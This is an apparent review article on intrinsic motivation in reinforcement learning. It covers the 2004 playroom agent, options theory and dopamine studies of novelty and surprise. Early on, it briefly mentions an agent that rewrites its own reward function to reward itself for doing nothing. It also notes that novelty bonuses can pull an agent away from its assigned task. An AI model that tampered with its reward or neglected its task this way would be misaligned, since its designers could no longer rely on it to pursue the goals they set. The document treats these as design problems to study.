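# Intrinsic Motivation and Self-Chosen Goals in Reinforcement Learning Agents

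## What does it mean for a learning agent to choose its own goals?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number, and in most applications a person decides what earns it, such as winning a game, delivering a parcel or keeping a robot upright. In intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning, the program computes some or all of its reward from its own experience, for instance from how badly it predicted what just happened, and this reward steers what it practises next. Researchers hope that a period of something like play will help a machine learn assigned tasks faster. Many of them also want a working model of why children and animals explore without an outside reward.

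People often describe such programs as setting their own goals. How far that is true depends on what "goal" means, and the literature uses the word for several different things.

### States, rewards and values

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which is a description of the present situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

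The agent tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The value of a state is the discounted total the agent can expect from there onwards, and a value function gives this number for every state. A corridor that gives no reward can have a high value because it leads to the room with the charger.

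An agent starts with poor guesses at these values and corrects them. Suppose a robot values a corridor at 4 and the doorway at its far end at 8. It rolls from the corridor to the doorway and receives no reward. Based on that one step, the corridor is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the old estimate was 3.2 too low. This difference is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received, plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before.

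δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2

The robot moves its estimate only part of the way to 7.2, since a single trip may mislead. The fraction it moves is called the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the corridor's new value is 4 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the everyday example of a commuter who predicts a 30-minute drive, but is stuck in a jam after 25 minutes and expects to need another 25. The commuter can raise the original estimate towards 50 without waiting to get home.

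The robot's error of 3.2 changes its estimate of the corridor but, unlike an intrinsic reward, adds nothing to the total it is trying to maximise. Barto (2012) similarly warns in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that, although many learning algorithms adjust when their predictions are wrong, an algorithm can do this without tending to seek out surprises.

Reinforcement learning does not depend on where the reward comes from. It requires a function that assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and it takes that function as given. *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Barto and Şimşek, 2005) points out that without a given reward function, the learning problem has no coherent definition. An agent free to rewrite its own reward function could give itself the maximum reward for doing nothing. The idea of an agent choosing its own goals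 therefore seems contradictory at first.

### Play, exploration and competence

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when a person does something for a separate outcome, such as a prize, a grade or a salary, and intrinsic when the activity is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, add that extrinsic motivation varies widely in how autonomous it is. For example, one student may work for a qualification because her parents insist, while another does so because she has chosen a career that requires it. So the source of a reward and how freely a person pursues it are separate matters, and this will turn out to be true of machines too.

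Clark Hull's drive theory, influential in the 1940s and 1950s, barely allowed for intrinsic motivation. Hull traced all behaviour to biological needs, such as food, water and the avoidance of pain. A need creates a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. Anything else an animal finds rewarding must have become so through learning, by regularly coming before food, water or relief from pain.

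Researchers repeatedly observed behaviour that Hull's theory explained poorly. Under some conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 Harlow, Harlow and Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle, and over many hours the monkeys learned to unlatch it without error, despite receiving no food or water for doing so. A defender of Hull could answer that the animals had previously learned to associate exploring with being fed. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists did not accept this. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they can have had much chance to learn such an association. Second, a learned reward stops being rewarding unless it continues to be paired with the original one, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding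 without such pairing. The second reason is stronger because it does not depend on how much a newborn can learn in a few weeks.

Some theorists amended the theory by adding drives. Harlow's group proposed a manipulation drive, and the finding that animals will learn for the chance to run in a wheel suggested an activity drive. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, thought these additions made the concept of a drive unrecognizable. As Barto recounts the argument, hunger comes from a need in the body's tissues, ends with a specific act that satisfies it, and is rewarding to reduce. The urge to explore comes from no such need and fades gradually. Animals that seek out novelty even seem to find an increase in the urge rewarding.

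White proposed grouping exploration, manipulation and play under competence, which he defined as an organism's capacity to deal effectively with its environment. He described the urge behind them as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". Animals play when they have no urgent bodily needs, and because no particular problem dictates what they learn, they gain general skills that are useful for later problems. White thought drive theory was incomplete rather than false, and he accepted its account of hunger. His idea was not wholly new, since Robert Woodworth had written of the "pleasure of being a cause" in 1918 (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019).

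In 1971, Edward Deci published three experiments that, according to the retrospective *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), gave psychologists a way to assess intrinsic motivation from behaviour. But the theory remained imprecise. Deterding and Guckelsberger (2026) complain that verbal theories often predict only that more of one thing goes with more of another, and never by how much. The term "competence" is one example of this imprecision. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) proposes separating four facets that psychologists have treated as one: effectance (having effects on the world), skill use, task performance and growth in capacity. In a learning agent, each would need a different reward function. An agent rewarded only for having effects might flick a light switch for ever, while one rewarded for growth in its abilities would have a reason to stop once it had mastered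 the switch.

### Moving the critic indoors

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Singh, Barto and Chentanez tried to give a machine something like White's competence and began by redrawing a diagram.

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent and an environment. Reward comes from a part of the environment called the critic, which evaluates the agent's behavior. This suits a backgammon program but is misleading for an animal, whose brain receives no numerical reward from the outside world. Food and praise are objects and events, and processes in the brain convert them into a reward signal that also depends on blood sugar, memories and accumulated knowledge. Singh and colleagues therefore divided the environment into an external environment, which is everything outside the animal or robot, and an internal environment, which is inside it and contains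 the critic. Their diagram labels the agent and internal environment together as the "organism", so "agent" strictly refers only to the learning component.

The equations do not change, and the critic still counts as outside the agent because the learning component cannot alter it at will. There is therefore no contradiction in saying that the organism generates its own reward but cannot award itself whatever it likes. The information available to the critic does change. With access to memory and predictions, it can reward novelty (how rarely the agent has met something before) or surprise (how far an observation departs from what the agent predicted). The same ringing bell may then earn a large reward on the first day and almost none on the hundredth.

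If the critic is always internal, all reward is in a sense intrinsic, as Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) noted in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*. Barto and Şimşek distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic reward by purpose. They called reward extrinsic if the reward function was made for one problem, and intrinsic if it was made to help with a wide class of problems. By 2012 Barto no longer drew a sharp boundary. He placed the two on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour affects survival and reproduction, with eating near the extrinsic end and play near the intrinsic end.

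For most purposes it is enough to look at what the reward is for. Extrinsic reward is reward for an outcome that matters outside the learning process, such as food, money or a finished task. Intrinsic reward is reward the agent computes from its own learning or experience. ("Agent" here has its everyday meaning of the whole organism, critic included, and most writers use it that way.)

The redrawing also supported a criticism of how engineers design rewards. A designer who wants a backgammon player writes a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then writes a different reward for the next problem, sometimes with considerable ingenuity. In effect, each problem gets its own hand-made motivational system. Singh and colleagues held that a machine's motivational system, like an animal's, should be sophisticated enough to serve many problems without a redesign. Such a system would lead the agent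 to collect reusable skills, which it could combine and adjust for each new problem instead of starting again from its most basic actions. Barto and colleagues accepted that some of these skills would prove useless. They asked only that intrinsic reward do a reasonable job of finding good candidates, since later tasks would show which were worth having.

Barto and Şimşek acknowledged that adding intrinsic reward to a task changes the problem the agent is solving, and that the agent may neglect the task to pursue its intrinsic goals. They suggested making intrinsic rewards fade with time, or separating a developmental phase with only intrinsic reward from a mature phase with only extrinsic reward, though they granted that a strict separation is unrealistic.

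Still, rewarding an agent only for the outcome one cares about is not always the best way to get that outcome. Barto describes simulations in which a search program trained agents under many different reward functions and scored the agents by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across several environments. Functions that also rewarded behaviour useful in nearly every environment could produce fitter agents than those that rewarded only the bare essentials of survival. The simulated worlds were small, but the results help explain why a taste for play might evolve.

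### Reward signal, target and skill

Singh and colleagues built an agent that could move an eye and a hand in a simulated playroom. The room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out under the right conditions. Three different things in this setup could be called the agent's goal.

The agent maximises its reward signal. In the playroom, it received reward for changes in light or sound, in proportion to how poorly it had predicted them. The designers wrote that rule, and the agent could not change it. When textbook writers say that reward defines an agent's goal, they are using "goal" in this sense.

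A target is a particular state that the agent works towards for a time, such as the light being on. The agent took up the light first and the music afterwards because of what it had stumbled on and how well it could predict it, not because the program specified that order. But the designers decided what could become a target by building the agent to treat changes in light and sound intensity as salient events, meaning events worth noticing. An agent's goal space is the set of goals it can represent, and therefore choose. The playroom agent's goal space was small.

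A skill, technically called an option, is a learned way of reaching a target, such as flicking a switch by moving the eye to it, moving the hand to where the eye is looking, and then flicking. An option consists of a policy, the set of states where it can start, and a rule for when it ends. The agent learned the policy and gradually widened the set of starting states. The designers supplied the elementary movements and the template that every option follows.

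Targets, skills and rewards do not always occur together in practice. When the agent first turned the light on by accident, it acquired a target that it did not yet have the skill to reach. Much later, the skill was reliable and the surprise had mostly worn off, so switching the light on brought little reward. The agent kept doing it because light was a step on the way to music and to the monkey's cry. An agent could also have a reward signal and no targets, if its designer only rewarded it for entering unfamiliar states and gave it no way to represent a state as something to aim at.

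Training a skill, or option, usually requires another number that is easy to mistake for the reward signal. Barto and Şimşek call it a pseudo-reward. It scores whether the option has reached its target, and the learning algorithm uses it to improve the option's policy. They reserve the word "motivation" for intrinsic reward because intrinsic reward directly influences whether the agent takes up an option, while the pseudo-reward does not.

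"Choose" also has a weaker meaning here than usual. The playroom agent had no separate faculty for deliberating about what to want. It picked a target the same way it picked any other action, by comparing the estimated values of the elementary movements and options open to it and usually taking the highest. But two copies of the same program, placed in different rooms, will end up with different targets and skills even though they share the same reward signal. The designer fixed what the copies share, and the differences come from what each one met and learned. The agent chooses its own goals only in this sense. If Barto is right about evolution, children are in a comparable position, because natural selection made exploration rewarding without making light switches in particular a goal.

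## Do dopamine neurons reward novelty?

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many of these neurons have their cell bodies in the midbrain and send long fibres, called axons, to the striatum, a forebrain structure that helps an animal select actions and learn from their results. Many dopamine neurons fire in a brief burst in response to a new and noticeable sound or light, and the burst shrinks as it becomes familiar. Singh, Barto and Chentanez modelled their playroom agent partly on this response. The agent's reward for a change in light or sound also shrank as the agent learned to predict the change.

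Experiments since 2004 show that new and surprising events raise dopamine in parts of the striatum. They give much less support to the idea that this dopamine acts as a reward that leads animals to seek out new things.

### Bursts that fade

By the late 1990s, the leading view was that dopamine bursts carry the reward prediction error. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, review the recordings that support this view. In one experiment, a monkey rested its hand on a key until it heard a sound, then pressed a lever to get juice. Early in training, a dopamine neuron fired when the juice came. Once the monkey had learned the routine, the neuron fired at the sound instead. In another experiment, when expected juice failed to arrive, firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

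The formula for the error gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 2. We can ignore discounting because a trial lasts only a few seconds. After training, the sound raises the expected reward from 0 to 2, so the error at the sound is 2. When the juice comes, the error is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. If the juice does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

The formula gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for a new tone that no reward has ever followed, so dopamine neurons should not fire a burst. Yet when Horvitz, Stewart and Jacobs played unfamiliar tones to cats, they recorded a dopamine neuron that fired a burst at the tone and then dipped below its usual rate. The response persisted for many trials.

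The prediction-error theory can explain some dopamine bursts at unrewarded events. In another experiment, a monkey faced two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did. When the door of the empty box opened, a dopamine neuron still gave a small burst, followed by a dip. Kakade and Dayan suggested that for a fraction of a second the monkey could not tell which door had opened. If food is worth 2 and the chances are even, the expected reward rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 when the monkey recognises the door, giving prediction errors about food of +1 and then −1. This explanation depends on the monkey knowing a similar door that did lead to food. Kakade and Dayan thought the theory needed an addition to explain bursts at tones that were simply new.

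### Two kinds of bonus

The simplest addition is a novelty bonus, an extra quantity n that counts as reward and shrinks as a state becomes familiar:

δ = r + n(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

If a new tone brings a bonus of 1, the prediction error at the tone is 1 even though no food follows. If the bonus is 1 divided by the trial number, it falls to 0.5 on the second trial and 0.1 on the tenth. Learning cannot remove the dopamine burst any sooner, because the bonus arrives with the tone and so the tone cannot predict it in advance.

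This produces a burst but no dip. To get a dip, Kakade and Dayan let the bonus last for two time steps, as it might if the brain were slow to work out what is new. Over a few trials, the animal learns to expect the bonus at the second step, but the bonus keeps shrinking and eventually falls below what the animal expects. In one of their simulations, the bonus lost about a quarter of its size per trial and the step size was 0.3. By the fourth trial, the animal expects about 0.35 but receives 0.30, so the error is slightly negative. This dip is shallower than the one in the cat.

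A novelty bonus can also draw an agent away from a real reward. Suppose a robot can either drive to a charger for a one-time reward of 5 or sit in an unfamiliar cupboard that gives a bonus of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a bonus that never faded would make the cupboard worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the robot would stay there. A bonus that fades quickly does less harm.

Kakade and Dayan's alternative is a shaping bonus, which they took from work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Each state gets a number Φ, called its potential, and new states get a high one. The agent receives the change in potential as it moves from one state to the next, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the error becomes:

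δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the cupboard has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, the robot receives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 on entering and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain. Staying inside does not help either, since each further step gives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Added up with discounting, the bonuses along a path are

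(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the path ends in a state with zero potential, or continues forever with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it changes the value of every plan from that state by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus can still change what the agent tries while it is learning.

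A shaping bonus produces a burst followed by a dip without further assumptions. The potential rises from 0 to 1 when the tone begins, which makes the error positive, and drops back a moment later, which makes the error negative. The response also fades even if the potential does not, because the learned values gradually offset it.

With a shaping bonus, the dip should appear the first time the animal hears the tone, whereas with a novelty bonus it should develop only through learning. The cat recordings did not show clearly how the dip developed, so they could not distinguish between the two proposals. Kakade and Dayan also pointed out that the mathematical guarantee holds for fixed potentials and may fail if the brain lowers a state's potential as the state becomes familiar, as one would expect of a potential based on novelty.

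### Discovering what caused the flash

Both kinds of bonus keep the idea that dopamine signals an error in predicting reward, broadly understood. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *Is the short-latency dopamine response too short to signal reward error?*, doubted this because of the timing. Dopamine neurons typically begin a burst of firing 70 to 100 milliseconds after an unexpected event, and the burst lasts no more than 200 milliseconds. An animal takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to turn its eyes towards something, so the burst usually begins before the animal has looked at the event, and often before it could know whether the event was good or bad.

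Redgrave and Gurney later developed the argument with an example from Edward Thorndike's early experiments, in which a hungry cat learned to escape from a cage by pressing a pedal that released a pin. The cat's dopamine neurons would probably have fired at the click of the pin, before the door fell open and several seconds before the cat tasted the fish outside.

They proposed that early visual signals reach dopamine neurons mainly from the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives input directly from the eye and responds within about 40 milliseconds. Its neurons are very sensitive to things that appear, disappear or move, but much less so to colour and shape. It can therefore detect that something has happened and where, but is poorly equipped to identify what it was. In anaesthetised rats, a flash of light produced no response in the deep layers of the colliculus or in dopamine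 neurons. Injecting a drug that released the colliculus from inhibition restored both responses, while similar treatment of the visual cortex left the dopamine neurons unresponsive.

Dopamine neurons respond differently to pictures that predict large rewards and pictures that predict small ones, which is an obvious objection to the claim that their burst comes too early to reflect value. Redgrave and Gurney replied that most of those experiments had shown the pictures in different places on a screen, which the colliculus can distinguish. But Redgrave later co-authored work on primates in which dopamine neurons still responded quickly to reward-predicting cues after the experimenters had deactivated part of the colliculus. The cortex can evidently supply fast signals too, which weakens the claim that the burst is too early.

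On Redgrave and Gurney's theory, the dopamine burst helps an animal find out which of its actions caused an event. Suppose a rat brushes against a lever and a light unexpectedly comes on. The burst reaches the striatum while activity there still reflects what the rat was doing and where it was. Dopamine strengthens the connections that were active, so the rat becomes more likely to do something similar. Because its movements vary a little each time, it can learn that the light depends on pressing the lever and not on turning its head. As the rat learns to predict the light, the burst fades and the repetition stops, but the rat now knows how to turn on the light and can do so later.

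*Dopamine-mediated action discovery promotes optimal behavior ‘for free’* (Shah and Gurney, 2011) describes a simple simulation in which an agent that reached a salient event became more likely to repeat every action that had led there, with the most recent actions strengthened most. The agent's routes grew shorter because the necessary actions were strengthened faster than the others, although nothing in the program represented the cost or value of an action. If the signal continued long after the agent had learned the route, however, unnecessary actions returned, so on this account the dopamine burst has to fade for the learning to turn out well.

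Some behaviour fits the theory. *A biologically plausible embodied model of action discovery* (Bolado-Gomez and Gurney, 2013) models an experiment by Gancarz and colleagues. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a dark chamber with two holes. For six daily sessions, poking their noses into either hole did nothing. For the next ten, one hole could trigger a flash of light, on average once every two minutes. The rats came to prefer that hole, and the preference later declined. In the model, a simulated robot had two blocks to bump into instead of holes. Dopamine-driven learning alone could not reproduce the rats' behaviour, so Bolado-Gomez and Gurney had to add a second effect that made an object attract more attention while its consequences remained unpredictable. When every bump produced a flash, the robot's interest rose and fell quickly. The laboratory that ran the original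 experiment later tested rats this way, and they also lost interest quickly.

Nobody measured dopamine in those rats, and an agent with a fading novelty bonus would also poke for a while and then stop. Separating the theories requires measuring dopamine when novelty, surprise and reward vary independently.

### Different signals in different places

In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in several parts of the striatum in mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows when the cells are active, and used optical fibres to measure the glow in the neurons' axons. The mice then smelled odours that were new to them.

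Menegas and colleagues found that new odours strongly activated dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum, at the back, in pooled recordings from 12 mice. The response shrank over the first 30 presentations. In the ventral striatum, which is lower and further forward, they found no reliable response in 13 mice, even the first time the animals smelled the odour. Dopamine axons there behaved much as the reward theory predicts. They responded to unexpected water and came to respond to odours that predicted water, and their activity dipped when expected water didn't arrive.

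Axons in the tail also responded to water, but they responded to puffs of air in the face and a quiet tone too, and their activity did not dip when expected water was missing. Menegas and colleagues concluded that theorists should stop treating novelty as a bonus added to the reward signal. They suggested that dopamine in the tail directs attention to stimuli that might matter, good or bad, while dopamine in the ventral striatum carries the reward prediction error. The response to a new odour faded more slowly if the odour predicted water or an air puff than if it predicted nothing, which supports the link with attention.

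This is strong evidence against a single novelty bonus broadcast to the whole striatum, but it does not rule out bonuses in other circumstances. Earlier studies found that new places raised dopamine in the ventral striatum, which the new odours in this experiment did not. The glow also averages over many axons and does not directly measure dopamine release. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that when people chose between familiar and unfamiliar pictures for a chance of winning £1, activity in the ventral striatum did fit a prediction error with a novelty bonus. But the brain scans used in that study track blood flow and cannot isolate dopamine.

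Newer sensors detect dopamine itself. Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, used one in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In one experiment, mice learned that a tone preceded a mild electric foot shock, and then on a fifth of trials the shock did not come. Dopamine rose when the shock failed to arrive. Kutlu and colleagues count the omission as a form of novelty, but it is also better than the mouse expected, so a reward prediction error would rise too.

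Their other experiments are harder to explain that way. On some trials, they switched on an unfamiliar light with the tone and still delivered the shock. In separate sessions, they presented an unexpected light or tone between repeated shocks. Dopamine rose in these cases too, and the novelty altered the dopamine response to later cues and shocks. It is not clear why the accumbens responded to novelty here when Menegas and colleagues found no response to new odours in the ventral striatum. The two studies used different sensors and stimuli. A mouse that has just received several shocks may also react to a light differently from one that is waiting for water.

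### Surprise about things that do not matter

A familiar event can be surprising if it comes at an unexpected time. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used this to separate surprise from novelty. They presented rats with neutral cues in pairs, A always before B and C always before D, with no food or punishment afterward. In 14 rats, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum rose at every cue at first. The responses declined with repetition, as novelty responses should, but they declined faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding cue, than for A and C, which came without warning.

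Costa and colleagues then reversed the order of the cues for five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. Dopamine responses to B and D in the accumbens returned at once. The rats had met those cues many times, so novelty cannot explain the return. For another six rats, the researchers swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again at the second cue of each pair, though more slowly, over one to three seconds. A second cue still followed each first cue, so the rats must have learned to expect a particular one.

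This supports the part of Redgrave and Gurney's theory that treats dopamine as an error signal about events in general. It also resembles the playroom agent's reward for surprise more closely than a response to novelty would. But when Costa and colleagues later paired B with food, they found the usual reward prediction errors at the same sites. So the accumbens and the rest of the striatum do not divide neatly into one region for reward and another for everything else.

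Costa and colleagues argue that the rats did not find the cues rewarding in themselves. If A and C had worked like food, the responses to them should have grown over time, as the response to B did once food followed it. They also cite earlier work in which animals did not learn to work for cues trained in this way. The first argument is weaker against a bonus that fades with familiarity, such as Kakade and Dayan's novelty bonus, which would not grow either. The second bears more directly on whether dopamine rewards surprise. An animal can learn from an error what follows what without wanting more errors, which is the distinction Barto drew for learning algorithms.

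### Looking for something new

Unlike these experiments, the one in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, 2022) let the animals choose novelty. Four monkeys learned that when they looked at a familiar pattern on a screen, another pattern would replace it. Some familiar patterns led to one they had never seen, and others led to one they already knew. The monkeys got the same juice at the same time whatever they did. All four moved their eyes faster to the patterns that led to something new, and the three monkeys given a direct choice preferred those patterns.

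Dopamine neurons mostly did not respond to the patterns that predicted novelty. If they drove this preference, they should have, just as they respond to a sound that predicts juice. Of 32 probable dopamine neurons, 14 responded more to unexpected juice than to a sign that no juice was coming, but only one was significantly more active on trials with novelty, and one was less active. The researchers found the signal they were looking for in the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, where 22 of 103 neurons were more active when a new pattern was present or about to appear. Many increased their firing just before the monkey moved its eyes.

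Ogasawara and colleagues also tested whether the zona incerta contributes to the behaviour by injecting a drug that temporarily silenced it on one side of the brain. The monkeys' preference for novelty weakened when the pattern appeared on the opposite side of the screen, but did not weaken significantly when it appeared on the same side, so general drowsiness or loss of interest is an unlikely explanation. Recordings from 17 other brain areas suggested that part of the temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, is a likely source of the predictions.

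These results are the most direct evidence against dopamine as the reward for seeking novelty, but 32 neurons is a small sample. It could easily have missed the neurons that reach the tail of the striatum, where Menegas and colleagues found novelty responses, because they make up only part of the dopamine system. Brain scans also leave some room for doubt. *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection* (Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2007) found that cues predicting new images activated the region of the human midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. That region also contains other kinds of neuron, so the scans do not show which ones responded.

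Mammals seek or avoid new objects depending on the context, according to Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues (2022) in *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species*. A fixed reward for novelty would explain why they seek new objects but not why they avoid them.

### A finch practising its song

Dopamine may still reward animals for something other than food or novelty. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by practising thousands of times, and nobody feeds them for a good performance. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine in Area X, the part of the finch's basal ganglia devoted to song, while six young birds practised between the ages of 61 and 100 days. (The basal ganglia are the group of structures to which the striatum belongs.)

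They followed 25 syllables, the short sounds that make up a song, and took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition. They judged its quality by how close it came to the same bird's adult version, compared with the average for the previous 11 attempts. They then compared the best tenth of each day's renditions with the worst tenth. Dopamine rose after the relatively good renditions in 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the relatively poor ones in all 25. The changes began roughly a quarter of a second after the syllable started.

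The same rendition came with more dopamine after a run of poor attempts than after a run of good ones, as expected of a prediction error based on song quality instead of food. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change later that day. Kasdin and colleagues identified which changes in sound came with higher dopamine in blocks of 150 renditions, and showed that the bird's later singing tended to move in that direction.

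Judging a young bird's singing by its own adult song is somewhat circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever it follows, the adult song will resemble the renditions that came with high dopamine, whatever made the dopamine rise. Comparing the bird's singing with its tutor's song helps with this problem. When a bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with the feature came with more dopamine than those without it.

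Kasdin and colleagues say that proving cause and effect will require switching dopamine on or off after particular syllables in young birds. Similar experiments in adults have already changed the pitch of their songs. In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) also found that dopamine in young finches tracked song quality from one rendition to the next. They report that another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, is also necessary for the learning and helps raise dopamine during singing, but does not itself track quality.

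A finch evaluates its singing internally, against a song it learned from an adult tutor. Young males memorise the tutor's song, typically by about 35 days of age, and then practise until they can reproduce it. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how the bird's brain could use this memory to evaluate its singing. A simulated brain circuit is exposed to the tutor's song and learns to cancel it out, so that the song eventually produces little activity. When the bird later sings, the activity that isn't cancelled measures its mistakes. A simple reinforcement learning agent trained on this signal learned to copy the song.

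In Singh and colleagues' terms, the finch's critic is inside the organism, so nobody outside has to reward it. But the finch does not choose what to sing. If it were raised with a different tutor, it would use the same kind of internal signal to learn a different song. The playroom agent had more freedom to choose, since it had several possible targets.

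## How did the 2004 algorithm turn surprise into skills?

At first, the playroom agent could not reach any of its several possible targets on purpose. By the end, it could make the toy monkey cry out, which takes 14 elementary actions in the right order. Singh and colleagues built the agent mostly from existing learning methods. They added a rule that creates a new skill when something noticeable happens, and a reward for surprise that leads the agent to practise that skill.

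Later experiments by members of the same group suggest that most of the benefit came from the skills. An agent with skills learned a rewarded task much faster than one without them, while an extra reward for surprise helped little and sometimes slowed learning.

### Skills as options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) sets out the theory of options on which the algorithm is based. One example is an option for docking a robot with its battery charger. The option can start wherever the charger is in sight. Its policy steers the robot towards the charger, and it ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

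An option's policy chooses each action based on the current state, unlike a recorded sequence of movements. If someone pushes the robot sideways, the option steers it back. An ordinary action counts as a one-step option, so options can use other options the same way they use actions. For example, an option for turning on music can begin with the option for turning on the light.

To decide whether an option is worth starting, the agent needs to know where it leads. An option model is the agent's prediction of where the option will end and how much reward it will bring on the way. For a starting state s and a possible end state x, the first part of the model is

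P(x | s) = Σₖ γᵏ × (probability that the option ends in x after exactly k steps)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the docking option always reaches the charger in three steps. Then P is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it always took one step, P would be 0.9. So P is not strictly a probability, since it combines how likely the outcome is with how soon it comes. This makes it convenient for planning. If being at the charger is worth 10, starting the three-step option is worth about 7.3, plus any reward collected on the way.

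Sutton and colleagues tested such models in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A planner with no options works outwards from the goal one square at a time, so after two rounds of calculation it had correct values only for squares within two steps of the goal. With options for walking to each hallway, and accurate models of those options, the planner had accurate values for every square after two rounds. This was a favourable case because the goal was in a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, and the agent also needed ordinary actions. More skills don't always help, since Sutton and colleagues also cite work in which extra options slowed planning.

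In most work before 2004, designers chose an agent's options and specified where each one could start, when it ended and what reward would train it. Some programs found their own options, but generally from attempts at a single task. Singh and colleagues wanted the agent to form options before it had a task.

The 2004 algorithm also used intra-option learning to train many options at once. After every action, this method updates each option whose policy would have chosen the same action in that state, whether or not the agent was following that option. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor towards its charger and passes the kitchen. If its option for reaching the kitchen would have taken the same steps along the corridor, the robot's steps there also train that option.

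In the four-room grid, this method learned option models significantly faster than one that waited for each option to finish. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of it learns the correct values even of options the agent never follows. The proof assumes that each option always picks the same action in a given state and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### From an accident to a skill

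The playroom agent stores what it learns as action values. An action value, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. One set of these values, Q_B, guides its behaviour, apart from occasional random choices. Each option has its own set, which guides the agent while it follows that option.

At first Q_B contains nothing useful, so the agent acts at random. Suppose the room is dark, the agent's eye and hand happen to be on the light switch, and it flicks the switch, turning on the light. Let s be the state just before the flick and s′ the state just after. The change in light is a salient event.

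The agent has no option for turning on the light, so it creates one. The new option can start only in s, and it ends in s′. The agent has not yet learned the option's policy or model.

The critic then pays the intrinsic reward:

intrinsic reward = τ[1 − P(s′ | s)]

P comes from the model of the light-on option, and the constant τ sets the weight of surprise relative to extrinsic reward. Before the model has learned anything, P = 0, so the first flick gives the full reward of τ. As the model comes to predict the light, P rises and the reward shrinks.

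Next, the agent updates its option models by intra-option learning. If the step ended an option in s′, the agent moves that option's P(s′ | s) towards γ and its predictions for all other end states towards 0. If the option has not ended, the agent moves the prediction for s towards γ times the prediction for the next state. This spreads knowledge about the last step before the light comes on to earlier steps.

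The set of states where the option can start also grows backwards. For example, the agent's eye may later be on the switch while its hand is elsewhere. When it moves its hand to its eye, it arrives in s, where the light-on option can start, so it adds the earlier state to the option's starting states.

The same step also trains the agent's action values. The algorithm updates the behaviour values in Q_B using both extrinsic and intrinsic reward. It updates the values inside an option using extrinsic reward and a fixed pseudo-reward, here called the terminal value, for reaching the option's event. It does not use surprise to update the option's values, as Stout, Konidaris and Barto (2005) make explicit.

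This separation keeps a skill from decaying once it has become routine, because the terminal value that trains the option does not fade. If surprise trained the light-on option instead, its reward would disappear just as the agent became good at turning on the light, and the policy would no longer have a goal.

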